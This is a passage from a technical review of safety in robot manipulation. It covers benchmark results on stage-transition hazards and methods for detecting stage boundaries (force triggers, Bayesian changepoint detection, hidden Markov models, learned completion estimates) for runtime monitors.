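Naming the hazard had the opposite effect on a different kind of system. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and output text, as planners for a simulated household robot. At each step, the model picks one of 18 ready-made skills, such as "open" or "place on top", and the simulator carries it out, so the model never has to control a gripper.

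The 161 scenarios in IS-Bench contain 388 risks, each with a condition tied to a risky step. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before that step. For example, a robot that opens a cabinet and finds a stained plate inside must wipe the plate before putting an apple on it. The rest must be met afterwards, such as turning off the stove after use. Checking only the final state would pass a robot that put the apple on the dirty plate and then wiped the plate. IS-Bench checks the state just before the robot places the apple, and records a violation.

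With a general safety reminder, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the safety conditions that had to be met after a risky step, but only 16.7% of those that had to hold before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a planner can work out what to do after a risky step from its own list of actions (it turned the stove on, so it should turn it off), but must notice something in the current images to meet the conditions before one. The 16.7% result matters more for stage transitions because conditions that must hold before a step are entry conditions.

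When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o met 94.1% of the conditions that had to be met before a step, and its safe success doubled to 67.5%. When asked to identify the risks itself, it met more conditions than at baseline but completed far fewer tasks (53.8%), and its safe success stayed at 33.8%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer planners may score much higher.

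The two experiments differ in tasks, models and kind of output, so they don't isolate what makes a hazard description useful. They suggest that a planner that chooses whole skills can act on a warning that a policy producing motor commands can't. If so, a designer who knows about the bottle would do better to give the policy one instruction for the bottle and then another for the can, rather than one long instruction with a warning. SafeStage did not test this.

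### Safe or merely inactive

GR00T had the lowest violation rate on SafeStage's final-state hazards, 39.33%, but it was also the weakest policy, with 10.62% success over all tasks. Luo and colleagues note that its violation rate may be low partly because it rarely got as far as placing the object, so it had fewer chances to leave the object somewhere unsafe, such as the edge of a shelf.

Write *R* for the share of rollouts that reach a dangerous stage and *v* for the share of those in which the robot then breaks the rule. If the rule applies only in that stage, the violation rate over all rollouts is

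*R* × *v*.

Suppose one policy brings the jar to the shelf in 90% of rollouts and releases it badly in 20% of those, which gives a violation rate of 18%. Another reaches the shelf in 20% of rollouts and releases the jar badly in 60% of those, for a rate of 12%. The second policy is three times as likely to release the jar badly once it reaches the shelf, but it appears safer because it gets there less often.

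SafeStage's results don't give *R* directly, but the unsafe share of successes is a rough substitute for *v*. It was 79% for GR00T, 72% for π0.5, 71% for Cosmos3 and about 65% for DreamZero. By this measure the weakest policy was the least safe. (The comparison is imperfect, since each policy succeeds on a different mix of tasks.)

A less capable policy causes fewer of the hazards that come late in a task, but it can cause just as many of the early ones. GR00T violated the rule on initial hazards about as often as the stronger policies did, because disturbing a stack takes much less skill than completing the task. Even on the final-state tasks, GR00T's violation rate corresponds to about 354 rollouts, more than its 309 successes on the whole benchmark, so some violations must have happened in rollouts that did not reach the goal.

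A better way to separate caution from incapacity is to test the same movement in a harmless setting. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes that share a layout and a skill but differ in the object or target that makes the action dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a stove. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. A policy that does the harmless version and leaves the hazardous one alone is distinguishing between them, but a low rate of harm is little evidence of caution if the policy does neither.

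In the hazardous twin, unlike the coffee can example, the instruction itself asks for something harmful, so the robot should refuse, whereas SafeStage calls for an extra step first. The same method of measurement can be used for both problems. Chen and colleagues record three events in order. The robot *attempts* the task when its hand comes within ten centimetres of the relevant object. It *commits* when the hand or the carried object reaches a position just before the irreversible effect, such as the space above a trash bin's opening. It *succeeds* when the simulator registers the goal, which in the hazardous twin means the harm has occurred.

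They trained four policies on demonstrations of harmless tasks only, then tested them on ten pairs. Averaged over the pairs, the results were:

| Policy | Harmless twin completed | Hazardous twin completed | Hazardous twin, reached commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

All four policies completed the hazardous version of a task almost as often as the harmless version, so there is little sign that any of them avoided hazards. OpenVLA-OFT completed hazardous versions about one-fifth as often as π0, but it rarely completed the harmless versions either. More training on harmless tasks also made the policies more dangerous. Early in training, π0 never completed the task of spiking a drinking glass, but by the end it did so in 34% of rollouts.

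The commit event counts near misses that the success rate leaves out. On the power socket, NORA finished slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed much more often (62% against 46%), so its lower score probably reflects clumsier insertion. Because the commit event measures where the arm went, it can also fire when the hand is empty, which makes it less strict about physical danger than SafeStage's test. For example, a robot that drops the fork and then moves its bare gripper to the socket still counts as having committed, although the danger has mostly gone.

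One pair doesn't fit the pattern. When the task was to put an egg in a microwave, π0 committed in 11% of hazardous rollouts and 35% of harmless ones, and NORA committed in 8% and 48%. The lower rates in hazardous rollouts could reflect slight caution, but it is equally possible that the policies had trouble with an object they hadn't been trained on, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret such drops in general.

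Planners can also score well on safety while doing little of the task. In IS-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the safety conditions due before a risky step when it was given the exact conditions, but it completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. The score counts only conditions triggered by the planner's own actions, so a planner that makes little progress has few chances to violate one.

### Measuring how far a rollout got

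To separate *R* from *v*, a tester needs to know which stages each rollout reached. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, built a program called StageTracker to record this. For each task, it stores an ordered list of subgoals, each with a test of the simulator's state. For soaking a pan, the subgoals are pan in the sink, sponge in the sink, and water on. At every step, the program tests only the current subgoal. When the test passes, it marks that subgoal complete, records the time, and moves to the next.

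StageTracker never rechecks a completed subgoal. If the robot knocks the sponge out of the sink while reaching for the tap, StageTracker still lists the sponge subgoal as complete. This is suitable for finding the furthest point a rollout reached, but not for recording safety, because it would miss the drifting cabinet door and every other case where a finished stage is undone. Wang and colleagues found rollouts that reached every subgoal but failed the simulator's official success test. A subgoal may have been undone, or the official test may include a condition missing from the subgoal list.

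Testing one subgoal at a time also hides some ordering errors. Suppose the robot turns the water on first, then adds the pan and the sponge. The water is already running when the program reaches the third subgoal, so that subgoal passes at once, and the record lists the subgoals in the prescribed order. For safety work, a tester would need to log when each condition first became true, regardless of the current subgoal, and whether it still holds.

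Wang and colleagues used the tracker to study how disturbances affect GR00T N1.5 on four long kitchen tasks. They changed the lighting, turned the camera, shifted the starting position or blurred the images, and paired each disturbed rollout with an undisturbed one that had the same starting state and random seed. Success averaged 73.8% without disturbance. A moderate camera turn and a light blur each cut it by 18.8 percentage points, but the failures happened at different points in the task. Of the rollouts that the camera turn caused to fail, 19.0% failed before the first subgoal, compared with 36.4% for the blur.

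Under the heaviest blur, success fell to zero, and all 59 rollouts that had succeeded with clear images failed before the first subgoal. The study did not measure safety, but a count of hazards specific to the last subgoal would have been zero in those 59 rollouts because the robot, which could hardly see, never got that far.

Weak policies prevent useful measurements of this kind even without a disturbance. Wang and colleagues tested two other policies on the same four tasks under those conditions. One succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts and the other in 2 of 40, too few to show much about how a policy behaves in the final stage.

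### Ordinary tasks

All of SafeStage's tasks contain a trap, so its 70.84% might be a poor guide to everyday work. *SafeVLA-Bench* applies safety rules to existing benchmark tasks that were not designed around a hazard. On LIBERO, the tabletop benchmark from the chunk-length tests, fifteen policies had success rates above 90%, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of rollouts. On simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy.

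Policies that succeeded more often in the kitchen were not safer. Success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% among five policies tested on the same scenes, while the share of rollouts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, therefore also had the most unsafe successes, at 37.7% of all its rollouts. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed rollouts included a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones.

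The violations counted here are often minor. The rules limit contact force to 200 newtons, the movement of bystander objects to 5 millimetres and the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, so nudging a salt shaker by a centimetre is a violation. The rules may also not suit some tasks. In moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a rule in every success. In moving one from the counter into a cabinet, which is close to the jar example, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in 76.7% of its successes. Either the robots are very rough with cabinets or the limits are too tight for such confined spaces, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

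The rules also don't vary by stage. Inserting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so the benchmark drops the tilt rule for the whole task, even while the robot is carrying the bottle to the rack, when a tilt could matter. This avoids false alarms but misses real violations, so the limit should change with the stage.

### Real robots

There is less evidence from physical robots, but it supports the same conclusion. The largest set of results comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran π0 on a Franka arm across five families of tasks, with 100 trials per instruction. For safety, they used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unplugged power strip and an unlit cigarette. After training only on harmless demonstrations, the policy completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. It handed a dangerous object to the mannequin in 82 of 100 trials.

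Adding an equal number of automatically generated refusals to the training data cut hazardous completions to 0.4% and left harmless success at 47.4%. In these refusals, the arm approaches and then returns to a safe position before the commit event. The improvement seems to depend on the policy recognising particular kinds of scene. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in twins that looked alike or had similar instructions. This training also teaches the policy to refuse altogether, whereas the safe response to a stage-transition hazard is usually to wait or do another step first.

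Only a small pilot measures how often policies complete harmless instructions unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* includes 40 rollouts in which a low-cost SO-101 arm tried to put packages into a box. In 4 of the 26 successes (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%), the package slipped or fell before its intended release but still landed in the box. The true share could be higher, because the arm could not measure force and one of the researchers scored the videos for only two kinds of violation. By contrast, in one comparison in *MANIGUARD* (2026), a fine-tuned π0 had no unsafe outcomes in 30 simulated rollouts or in 30 physical ones, but zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

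### From test rates to accident rates

SafeStage measures how often a policy breaks a safety rule when a hazard is present, so these percentages are not accident rates. The risk in use also depends on how often hazards occur. Suppose one household task in 200 (an invented figure) involves a hazard like a bottle standing on the target. At a violation rate of 92%, a robot would make this mistake in about 0.46% of tasks, or roughly every other day if it did 100 tasks a day. Many of those mistakes would only tip over a plastic bottle. Nobody seems to have measured how often such hazards occur in real homes, so the violation rates can't yet be used to forecast how often robots would make these mistakes there.

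SafeStage's labels depend on thresholds that people chose. A contact counts only if it exceeds 0.1 newtons and lasts several frames, and each task has its own distances and angles. Luo and colleagues had reviewers judge 240 rollouts on video without seeing the automatic result. The reviewers agreed with 95.8% of the violations the program reported, and the program caught 98.8% of the violations they saw. The program therefore applies the rules much as people do, at least for events visible on video, though reviewers may miss very brief contacts and small clearances. Each task also has only one safety rule, so a "safe success" may include other kinds of damage.

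Simulation adds errors, and it is hard to tell whether they make a robot look safer or more dangerous than it is. Contact forces in a physics engine depend partly on how the engine calculates them, and brief impacts are smoother than in reality. SafeStage doesn't fully model sensor noise or material damage, so a real robot could be either less steady or less harmful than its simulated version.

These tests would be hard to reuse as runtime monitors on real robots because the scoring programs read every contact, every support relation and the exact position of every object from the simulator. The policies don't get this information, and neither would a monitor on a real robot, which has to infer from cameras, joint readings and perhaps a force sensor whether the bottle still stands on the can.

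## Finding stage boundaries in sensor signals

When the jar touches down on the shelf, several signals that a real robot can measure change. The load on the wrist falls as the shelf takes the jar's weight. The arm stops descending although its controller still commands it to, and in the camera image the gap under the jar closes. A program that reads these signals directly doesn't ask the policy whether it has finished, so it can disagree with a policy that is about to move on too early. (Trained completion outputs and vision-language judges are a separate approach, with errors of their own.)

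### One reading or two

Suppose the robot is lowering the jar, and the probability that the jar has reached the shelf is 0.10. The wrist sensor now reports less than half the jar's weight. Say this happens in 80% of readings when the jar is on the shelf and in 4% when it is still in the air, because the arm shakes. The reading is then 20 times likelier if the descent is over, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

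0.10 / 0.90 × 20 = 2.22, which is a probability of 2.22 / 3.22 = 0.69.

A robot that opened its hand at this point would drop the jar nearly a third of the time. A second low reading, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 44.4, a probability of 0.98. If the second reading shows the full weight instead, the probability falls to 0.32.

How far the arm moves while waiting for a second reading depends on how soon that reading comes. A force sensor that reports 100 times a second needs another 10 milliseconds, during which an arm descending at 5 centimetres per second presses down by half a millimetre. With a camera that takes 20 images a second, the arm presses down by 2.5 millimetres. *Robo-MLT* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory robot whose monitor samples the cameras every three quarters of a second and has to judge a step complete twice in a row.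 At the same speed, the arm would travel almost four centimetres between those two judgements, which would probably break the jar.

The arm can stop at the first low reading and open the fingers only after a second. A false first reading then does little harm, and waiting for the second only adds time. The same method works for a door at its stop, but not for a jar that is already slipping.

The readings need to be independent, and two taken 10 milliseconds apart may come from the same shake of the arm. If the jar has landed on the rim of a plate instead of the shelf, every force reading will still show contact. The height of the hand above the shelf would be a better second reading than more force data.

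### Event triggers that have to last

The simplest boundary detector marks a boundary when an event occurs, such as a force crossing a threshold, a gripper opening or a joint coming to rest. *Robot Contact Task State Estimation via Action Grammars* (2016) describes designers choosing force thresholds by experiment, and some recent work still uses fixed values. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) first cuts a recording wherever the gripper changes state. It then smooths the force signal, labels any segment averaging less than 2 newtons as free movement, and removes segments in which the robot moves less than 2 centimetres. The last rule prevents many tiny segments, but it could also remove contact that matters for a safe release. When a robot places a jar on a shelf, for example, the jar hardly moves while the shelf takes its weight.

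A trigger becomes more reliable if the event has to persist for several readings in a row. With the 80% and 4% from the jar example, independent readings and 20 readings a second, the averages are:

| Low readings required in a row | Wait after the jar lands | Time to a false trigger in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 1.25 s |
| 2 | 0.14 s | 32.5 s |
| 3 | 0.24 s | 13.6 min |

Each extra reading adds less than a tenth of a second on average and makes false triggers about 25 times rarer. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the statistics, describes the same trade-off for thresholds in general, where a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The trade-off in the table is unusually good because the readings are independent. But if the jar brushes a plate for a fifth of a second, that alone produces about four low readings in a row, and all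 three rules fire. The required duration therefore has to be longer than ordinary bumps, and noise between single readings is a poor guide to setting it.

A signal that hovers around a threshold can also switch a trigger on and off repeatedly. Hysteresis prevents this by using a high threshold to enter the contact state and a lower one to leave it. *FACTR 2* (2026) applies hysteresis to estimated external joint torque and divides recordings into free motion, pre-contact and contact. Because the torque is estimated, the method works on arms without a force sensor.

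However, methods that work on recordings can use hindsight. "Pre-contact" means the short interval just before a touch, so it can be labeled only after the touch has happened. *FR-VLA* (2026) likewise ends a contact interval at the last moment when the force still differs enough from its pre-contact level, so that brief gaps without force stay inside the interval. A monitor in the middle of such a gap can't determine whether the contact is over, so it has to wait or guess.

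### Changepoint detection

Thresholds require someone to know in advance what the new stage will look like in the signal. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, need only a model of how readings behave between changes. They track the run length *r*, the number of readings since the last change, and keep a probability for every value it could have. When a new reading arrives, the program does the following:

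1. For each run length *r*, it computes π(*r*), the likelihood of the new reading given the earlier readings in that run.
2. It lets each run continue: new *P*(*r* + 1) = *P*(*r*) × π(*r*) × (1 − *H*).
3. It lets each run end, and adds up the results: new *P*(0) = Σ *P*(*r*) × π(*r*) × *H*.
4. It divides all the values by their total, so that they sum to one.
5. It adds the reading to each run's statistics, such as its mean.

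*H* is the chance that a run ends at the current reading. Statisticians call it the hazard function, but "hazard" here does not mean danger. If a change is equally likely at every reading and changes come every λ readings on average, *H* is 1/λ.

Suppose λ = 100 and a jar is in the air. The probability is 0.99 that the current run is long and 0.01 that it has just begun. The next reading shows a sharp drop in load, which is 1,000 times as likely at the start of a new run as in the old one. Step 2 gives 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.99 = 9.9 for the new run and 0.99 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.98 for the old one. Step 3 gives 0.11 for a run that starts only now. Dividing by the total gives a probability of 0.90 for the new run and 0.09 for the old one.

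The remaining 0.01 is the probability of run length zero, *P*(0). With a constant *H*, *P*(0) is 0.01 after every reading, regardless of the sensor values, so a monitor can't detect a stage boundary by waiting for it to rise. The monitor has to track the total probability of short runs, such as those under five readings.

*H* can also depend on how long the run has lasted. If a cabinet door takes three to five seconds to open, a designer can set *H* near zero for the first two seconds and suppress many false alarms. But the program is then also more likely to miss a real change in those two seconds, such as the hand slipping off the handle.

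Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns and mining disasters, so we can't judge from their results how well it works on signals from a robot's wrist. They also assume that the readings within a run are independent draws from one distribution. The positions of a moving arm don't fit that assumption, and the program could report several changes during one smooth swing. The difference between the measured and the expected force would be a better input. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes earlier robot work that proposed boundaries at sudden changes in force and torque, then used the method to remove those caused by sensor noise.

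### Hidden Markov models

A changepoint detector can show that something changed, but not which stage the robot is now in. A hidden Markov model can estimate the stage if a designer specifies how stages follow one another and what readings each tends to produce. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the run-length recursion above as essentially the same as the standard method for hidden Markov models, with the run length in place of the stage.

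The forward update computes the probability of each stage *j* after reading *x*ₜ:

*P*ₜ(*j*) ∝ *P*(*x*ₜ | *j*) × Σᵢ *P*ₜ₋₁(*i*) × *P*(*i* → *j*).

The sum accounts for a possible change of stage since the last reading, and the factor in front compares the result with the new reading. The symbol ∝ means that the program divides by the total at the end.

*Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses such a model to follow the steps of an assembly, with probabilities set by hand instead of learned. From one reading to the next, the process stays in its step with probability 0.7, moves to the next with 0.225 and skips one with 0.075. An action recogniser names the correct step with probability 0.7, and its errors spread evenly over the others. Applied to the five stages of the jar task, these numbers give the following update when the recogniser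 outputs "release":

| Stage | Before | After allowing for a change | Likelihood of "release" | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.075 | 0.19 |
| Release the jar | 0.10 | 0.273 | 0.700 | 0.78 |
| Withdraw the arm | 0 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| Close the door | 0 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.002 |

These probabilities suit a sensor that takes readings slowly. A stage that continues with probability 0.7 lasts 3.3 readings on average, or a sixth of a second at 20 readings a second, so a faster sensor needs a much higher probability.

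The model can report a missing step only if it allows some probability of a skip. Suppose the robot is known to be reaching in and the recogniser then outputs "withdraw". With the probabilities above, withdrawal has a probability of 43%. If the designer forbids skips and gives their share to the next stage, that probability is zero. Further "withdraw" readings can then move the estimate to withdrawal only through a release that never took place. A strict order makes the estimate steadier, but it hides skipped steps, which a safety monitor should detect.

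In *Segmenting and Sequencing of Compliant Motions*, Hagos, Suomalainen and Kyrki (2018) ran the forward update on a robot arm. Their transition probabilities changed with the measured force, so contact made a change of stage more likely. In one task, the arm lowered a pen onto a sloping metal plate, slid it down to the bottom of a valley between two plates and then moved it along the valley. The same learned model handled starts on either side, and the estimated stage switched more smoothly than when the transitions depended on position. The work demonstrates that the method can run a robot. However, it shows these results in plots and reports no delay or error rate at the boundaries, so we can't tell how often the method would open a hand too soon.

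### Stages from demonstrations

The hidden Markov model needs a list of stages, and labelling recordings by hand takes a lot of work. Transition state clustering, which Krishnan, Garg and colleagues introduced for recordings of robotic surgery, derives the boundaries from the demonstrations. It assumes that each state in a movement is a linear function of the one before, and that this function stays the same for a while and then switches to another. The method finds these switches in every demonstration and groups those that occur at similar places and times. Switches that recur across demonstrations become boundaries, while isolated ones probably come from a hesitation or a correction. The method doesn't need to be given the number of groups in advance.

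Krishnan and colleagues used 67 recordings of needle passing and suturing, with hand-made notes on when the tool grasped or pierced something. They recovered 83% of the transitions that experts had marked in needle passing and 73% of those in suturing. Those results are almost a decade old and don't count false boundaries. Yamada, Colan and colleagues (2024), in *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance*, later adapted the idea for use during a training exercise, clustering camera features first and tool movements second. Accuracy on test recordings was 85.3%, but there were only 14 demonstrations in all. Each prediction took about 45 milliseconds to compute, which doesn't measure how long after a boundary the program detected it. When the program recognised a transition, it set the tool's orientation and overrode the operator's command, so a wrong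 boundary would have turned the tool at the wrong time.

A method that relies on what recurs can miss rare stages that matter for safety. If a cup blocks the shelf in two of forty demonstrations, moving the cup forms a tiny cluster, and the method could discard it as an accident. A person should look at the small clusters before deleting them.

Recent work on learned policies also cuts demonstrations into stages automatically. *When to Switch* uses abrupt changes in the recorded actions as boundaries between approaching, grasping and lifting. The policy predicted movements least accurately at these boundaries, where its errors jumped, and the jumps grew with the length of the action chunk. The method treats each boundary as approximate and gives the movements around it partial credit, since a transition takes several steps and the detected point may be slightly off.

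*Neural Network-Based In-Contact Task Segmentation of Demonstrated Robot Motions via Hand Guiding* (2026) instead trains a network on hand-labelled recordings of velocity, force and torque. One of its three movement types is the guarded motion, which by definition continues until a set force is reached. For example, when a robot lowers a jar onto a shelf, reaching that force marks the end of the stage.

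### Errors at the boundary

Researchers usually score stage recognition by the share of video frames labelled correctly. *Multi-Modal Gesture Recognition from Video and Surgical Tool Pose Information* (2025), for example, cites a frame-wise accuracy of 89.3% for an earlier recogniser of surgical gestures. This score is a poor measure of transition timing. If the jar task takes 20 seconds, a monitor that reports all four stage boundaries a quarter of a second early still labels 95% of the frames correctly.

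Surgery makes the problem worse because, according to *SurgCBVR* (2026), the phases of a keyhole operation last minutes and each operation has only about six transitions. In plots from *SurgicalMamba* (2026), two strong recognisers also broke long phases into fragments, and the labels from one flickered around the short phases near the end.

Guo, Valdastri and Sarikaya (2026), in *TTDF*, scored the transitions themselves. They added filters one at a time to a program that labels one image per second in videos of gallbladder removal. They counted a reported transition as correct only if it had the right phases in the right order and was close enough to the true time.

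| Rule for reporting a transition | False reports per true transition | True transitions found | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change of label | 6.57 | 67% | 0 s |
| The new label must last five images | 2.43 | 64% | 5.0 s |
| Also, the order must occur in the training data | 1.36 | 64% | 5.0 s |
| Also, a trained filter must accept it | 0.60 | 53% | 6.3 s |

The five-image rule removed almost two thirds of the false reports, with little drawback besides the delay. But even the full system missed nearly half of the transitions, and more than half of its reports were wrong. Guo and colleagues don't state how large a timing error they allowed, and a wider tolerance would improve the results in every row.

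Five seconds may be acceptable in an operation whose phases last minutes, but here the jar would be on the shelf and the door closed before such a monitor detected the stage change. The filter on order also suits hazard detection poorly. It improves the score by discarding transitions that never occurred in the training videos, and a robot that skips a step can produce such a transition.

The best recent figures from a robot's own work come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues. They replayed 50 recorded blood-gas procedures, with 335 boundaries between steps, to a trained monitor and varied how many past images it received. They scored its frame-by-frame judgements by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1.

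| Images | On time | Early | Late | Missed | Average precision per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 148 | 12 | 3 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 317 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 321 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.941 |
| 6 | 333 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.967 |
| 8 | 309 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0.942 |

The monitors with four and eight images have almost the same score per frame, but the four-image monitor was early at five boundaries, while the eight-image monitor was never early and was late at 26. Which is better depends on the step. Withdrawing a blood sample before the analyser has finished ruins the test, while withdrawing it a little late wastes time, so the eight-image monitor is probably safer here even though it got more boundaries wrong. When a gripper is pulling on a door that has reached its stop, detecting the boundary late is the dangerous error. The six-image monitor avoids this trade-off, at least on these recordings,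 which show people steering the robot through the procedure. A policy's own attempts may well have messier boundaries.

### When the signal misleads

All these methods detect changes in a signal, but a signal can change while the stage stays the same. If the jar knocks against the door frame on the way in, the knock could set off a force trigger meant to detect contact with the shelf. If someone switches on a lamp, an image-based detector would register a changepoint. Checking several signals together removes many such errors, since a lamp doesn't alter the load on the wrist.

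The opposite problem, a missed transition, is harder to fix. *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2021) distinguishes collisions, which produce large spikes in force, from changes of contact without an impact. The size of a spike depends on the speed of approach and the hardness of the objects, so a robot that sets a jar down gently produces a fainter signal than one that bangs it down. A threshold tuned on rough demonstrations may miss the gentle placement. The drop in load on the wrist is a better signal here because it doesn't depend on speed.

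Some dangerous changes don't appear in the signals a monitor reads. A door that drifts back behind the arm doesn't alter the wrist force until it hits. While the hand steadies it, a jar with its centre beyond the shelf's edge can press on the shelf just like a well-placed one. The monitor then correctly reports, with a probability of 0.98, that the jar has touched the shelf, and the jar falls when the fingers open. The entry condition for the release requires both that the jar touches the shelf and that it stands away from the edge, and the second requirement needs a separate measurement.

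A hidden Markov model can also assign a high probability to a stage when the robot is in a situation that none of its stages describe. Its probabilities always sum to one over the listed stages, so an arm pressing against a person's hand still gets the label of whichever stage fits best. The total that the program divides by in each update is a useful warning, because it becomes very small when the reading is unlikely under every stage. In the jar example, this total was 0.25. A monitor that keeps only the stage probabilities can't use this warning.

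## Learned estimates that a stage is complete

Many recent systems use camera images to estimate whether a stage is finished, with either a network trained for that purpose or a general vision-language model, instead of waiting for a particular change in force or motion. This also works for stages with no distinctive signal at the wrist, such as clearing a counter. But the training labels or the question given to the model determine what "finished" means, and that definition may leave out something the next stage needs.

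### What the networks learn to predict

Yang, An and colleagues (2025), in *SeqVLA*, gave π0, the predecessor of π0.5, a second output. Besides the next action chunk, the network computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *F* + *b*),

where *F* is a list of 1,024 numbers from the part of the network that generates movements, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output *p* estimates the probability that the robot should continue its current subtask. When *p* drops below 0.2, the robot stops, returns to a home position and receives the instruction for the next subtask.

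People labeled every frame of the demonstrations 1 while the movement still advanced the subtask and 0 afterwards. They switched to 0 only once the object was in its container and the gripper was fully open and no longer touching the container.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FurnitureVLA*, predict progress instead of a yes or no. Their two-armed robot assembles an IKEA table, shelf and chair. Alongside the 14 numbers that control the arms, their version of π0.5 outputs a fifteenth, which rises from 0 to 1 over each subtask. To make the training labels, they divide a subtask into *N* short movements and give each an equal share of the progress. During movement *i* (counting from zero), which starts at time *s*ᵢ and ends at *s*ᵢ₊₁, the label at time *t* is

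*i*/*N* + (1/*N*) × (*t* − *s*ᵢ) / (*s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ).

If putting the jar away consisted of reaching in, lowering, releasing and withdrawing, the label halfway through the lowering would be 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. Within each movement, the label depends on elapsed time, not on the jar's position. The network receives images, so it may learn that a toppled jar doesn't belong near the end of a subtask. But if every demonstration ends with an upright jar, the network can learn to predict a high value just from the arm withdrawing from the cabinet.

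Both systems keep the order of subtasks in a fixed list outside the network, so they can start a subtask at the wrong moment but can't change the order. Yang and colleagues report that SeqVLA eliminated the ordering errors that plain π0 made when packing salads and sweets. The list probably explains much of the difference, because SeqVLA received the right instruction each time, whereas plain π0 had to work out the order from complete demonstrations.

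The systems also place the boundary differently. Ma and colleagues end a subtask after the arms have withdrawn, because states without contact vary less between runs and give the next subtask a more predictable start. Their system averaged 80% success in simulation, compared with 48% for a π0.5 that received one instruction for the whole assembly. That comparison changes both the division into subtasks and the progress output, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. For the jar, this boundary would put the release in the middle of a subtask. A check after the withdrawal can stop the robot from closing the door on a leaning jar, but it comes too late to stop the gripper from releasing the jar over the shelf's edge.

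### Thresholds and spikes

A lower threshold makes SeqVLA slower to move on, because *p* is the probability of continuing. Yang and colleagues report that with a threshold of 0.1, the policy rarely gave the stop signal and had trouble ending a subtask at the right time. When they set the threshold too high, minor variations in the output often stopped the subtask early, and the robot's behaviour fluctuated. They chose 0.2 by experiment.

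The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *A* be the cost of moving on too early and *B* the cost of continuing a finished stage. If *p* is the true probability that the stage is unfinished, moving on costs *p* × *A* on average and continuing costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Moving on is therefore cheaper when

*p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*).

A threshold of 0.2 fits a task in which moving on early is four times as bad as continuing too long. That may be about right for adding tomatoes to a salad. For releasing a glass jar over a tiled floor, moving on early could easily be a hundred times as bad, and the threshold should then be about 0.01. But SeqVLA already rarely stopped at 0.1, so a threshold of 0.01 would probably leave the robot unable to finish. The calculation also assumes that *p* is a calibrated probability, which Yang and colleagues did not test. They did show that training both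 outputs together moved *p* closer to 0 or 1, which makes the exact threshold matter less, but *p* can still be wrong.

Ma and colleagues set their threshold at a progress of 0.95 and add a filter against isolated spikes. Call a reading high if it is at least 0.95. The robot moves on in either of two cases:

- The current reading and the one before it are both high.
- The current reading is high, the two before it are low, and some reading three or more steps back was high.

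Here is the rule applied to an invented sequence from a subtask that is about two thirds done.

| Step | Predicted progress | High? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | No | Continue |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | Continue, because no earlier reading was high |
| 3 | 0.66 | No | Continue |
| 4 | 0.96 | Yes | Continue, because step 2 is too recent for the second case |
| 5 | 0.68 | No | Continue |
| 6 | 0.69 | No | Continue |
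| 7 | 0.96 | Yes | Move on, because steps 5 and 6 were low and step 4 was high |

The filter ignores the first spike, as intended, but the third one ends the subtask even though no two high readings came in a row. The second case presumably keeps the robot from missing a real completion when the signal flickers, but as published it doesn't limit how far back the earlier spike can be. If 1% of the readings in an unfinished subtask were falsely high, independently of one another, then over 200 readings, roughly the length of a subtask in the paper's furniture tasks, the first case alone would end about 2% of subtasks early, and both cases together about 59%. Real prediction errors tend to cluster, so these figures only show how much the second case can matter. Looking back at most ten steps would remove most of the extra false alarms.

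### Checking conditions one at a time

A single number doesn't show why it is low. At *p* = 0.3, the jar may be in the air, or it may be on the shelf with a finger still under its rim. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ProLoop*, use a list of conditions instead. A language model turns each subgoal into a few desired conditions, such as "the mug is heated". The system also keeps a record of the state of the world and updates it after every action. A small trained network then compares each condition with the record and gives it one of three labels:

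- *Supported*: the evidence establishes the condition.
- *Unresolved*: the evidence doesn't establish the condition, but nothing conflicts with it.
- *Contradicted*: the evidence conflicts with the condition.

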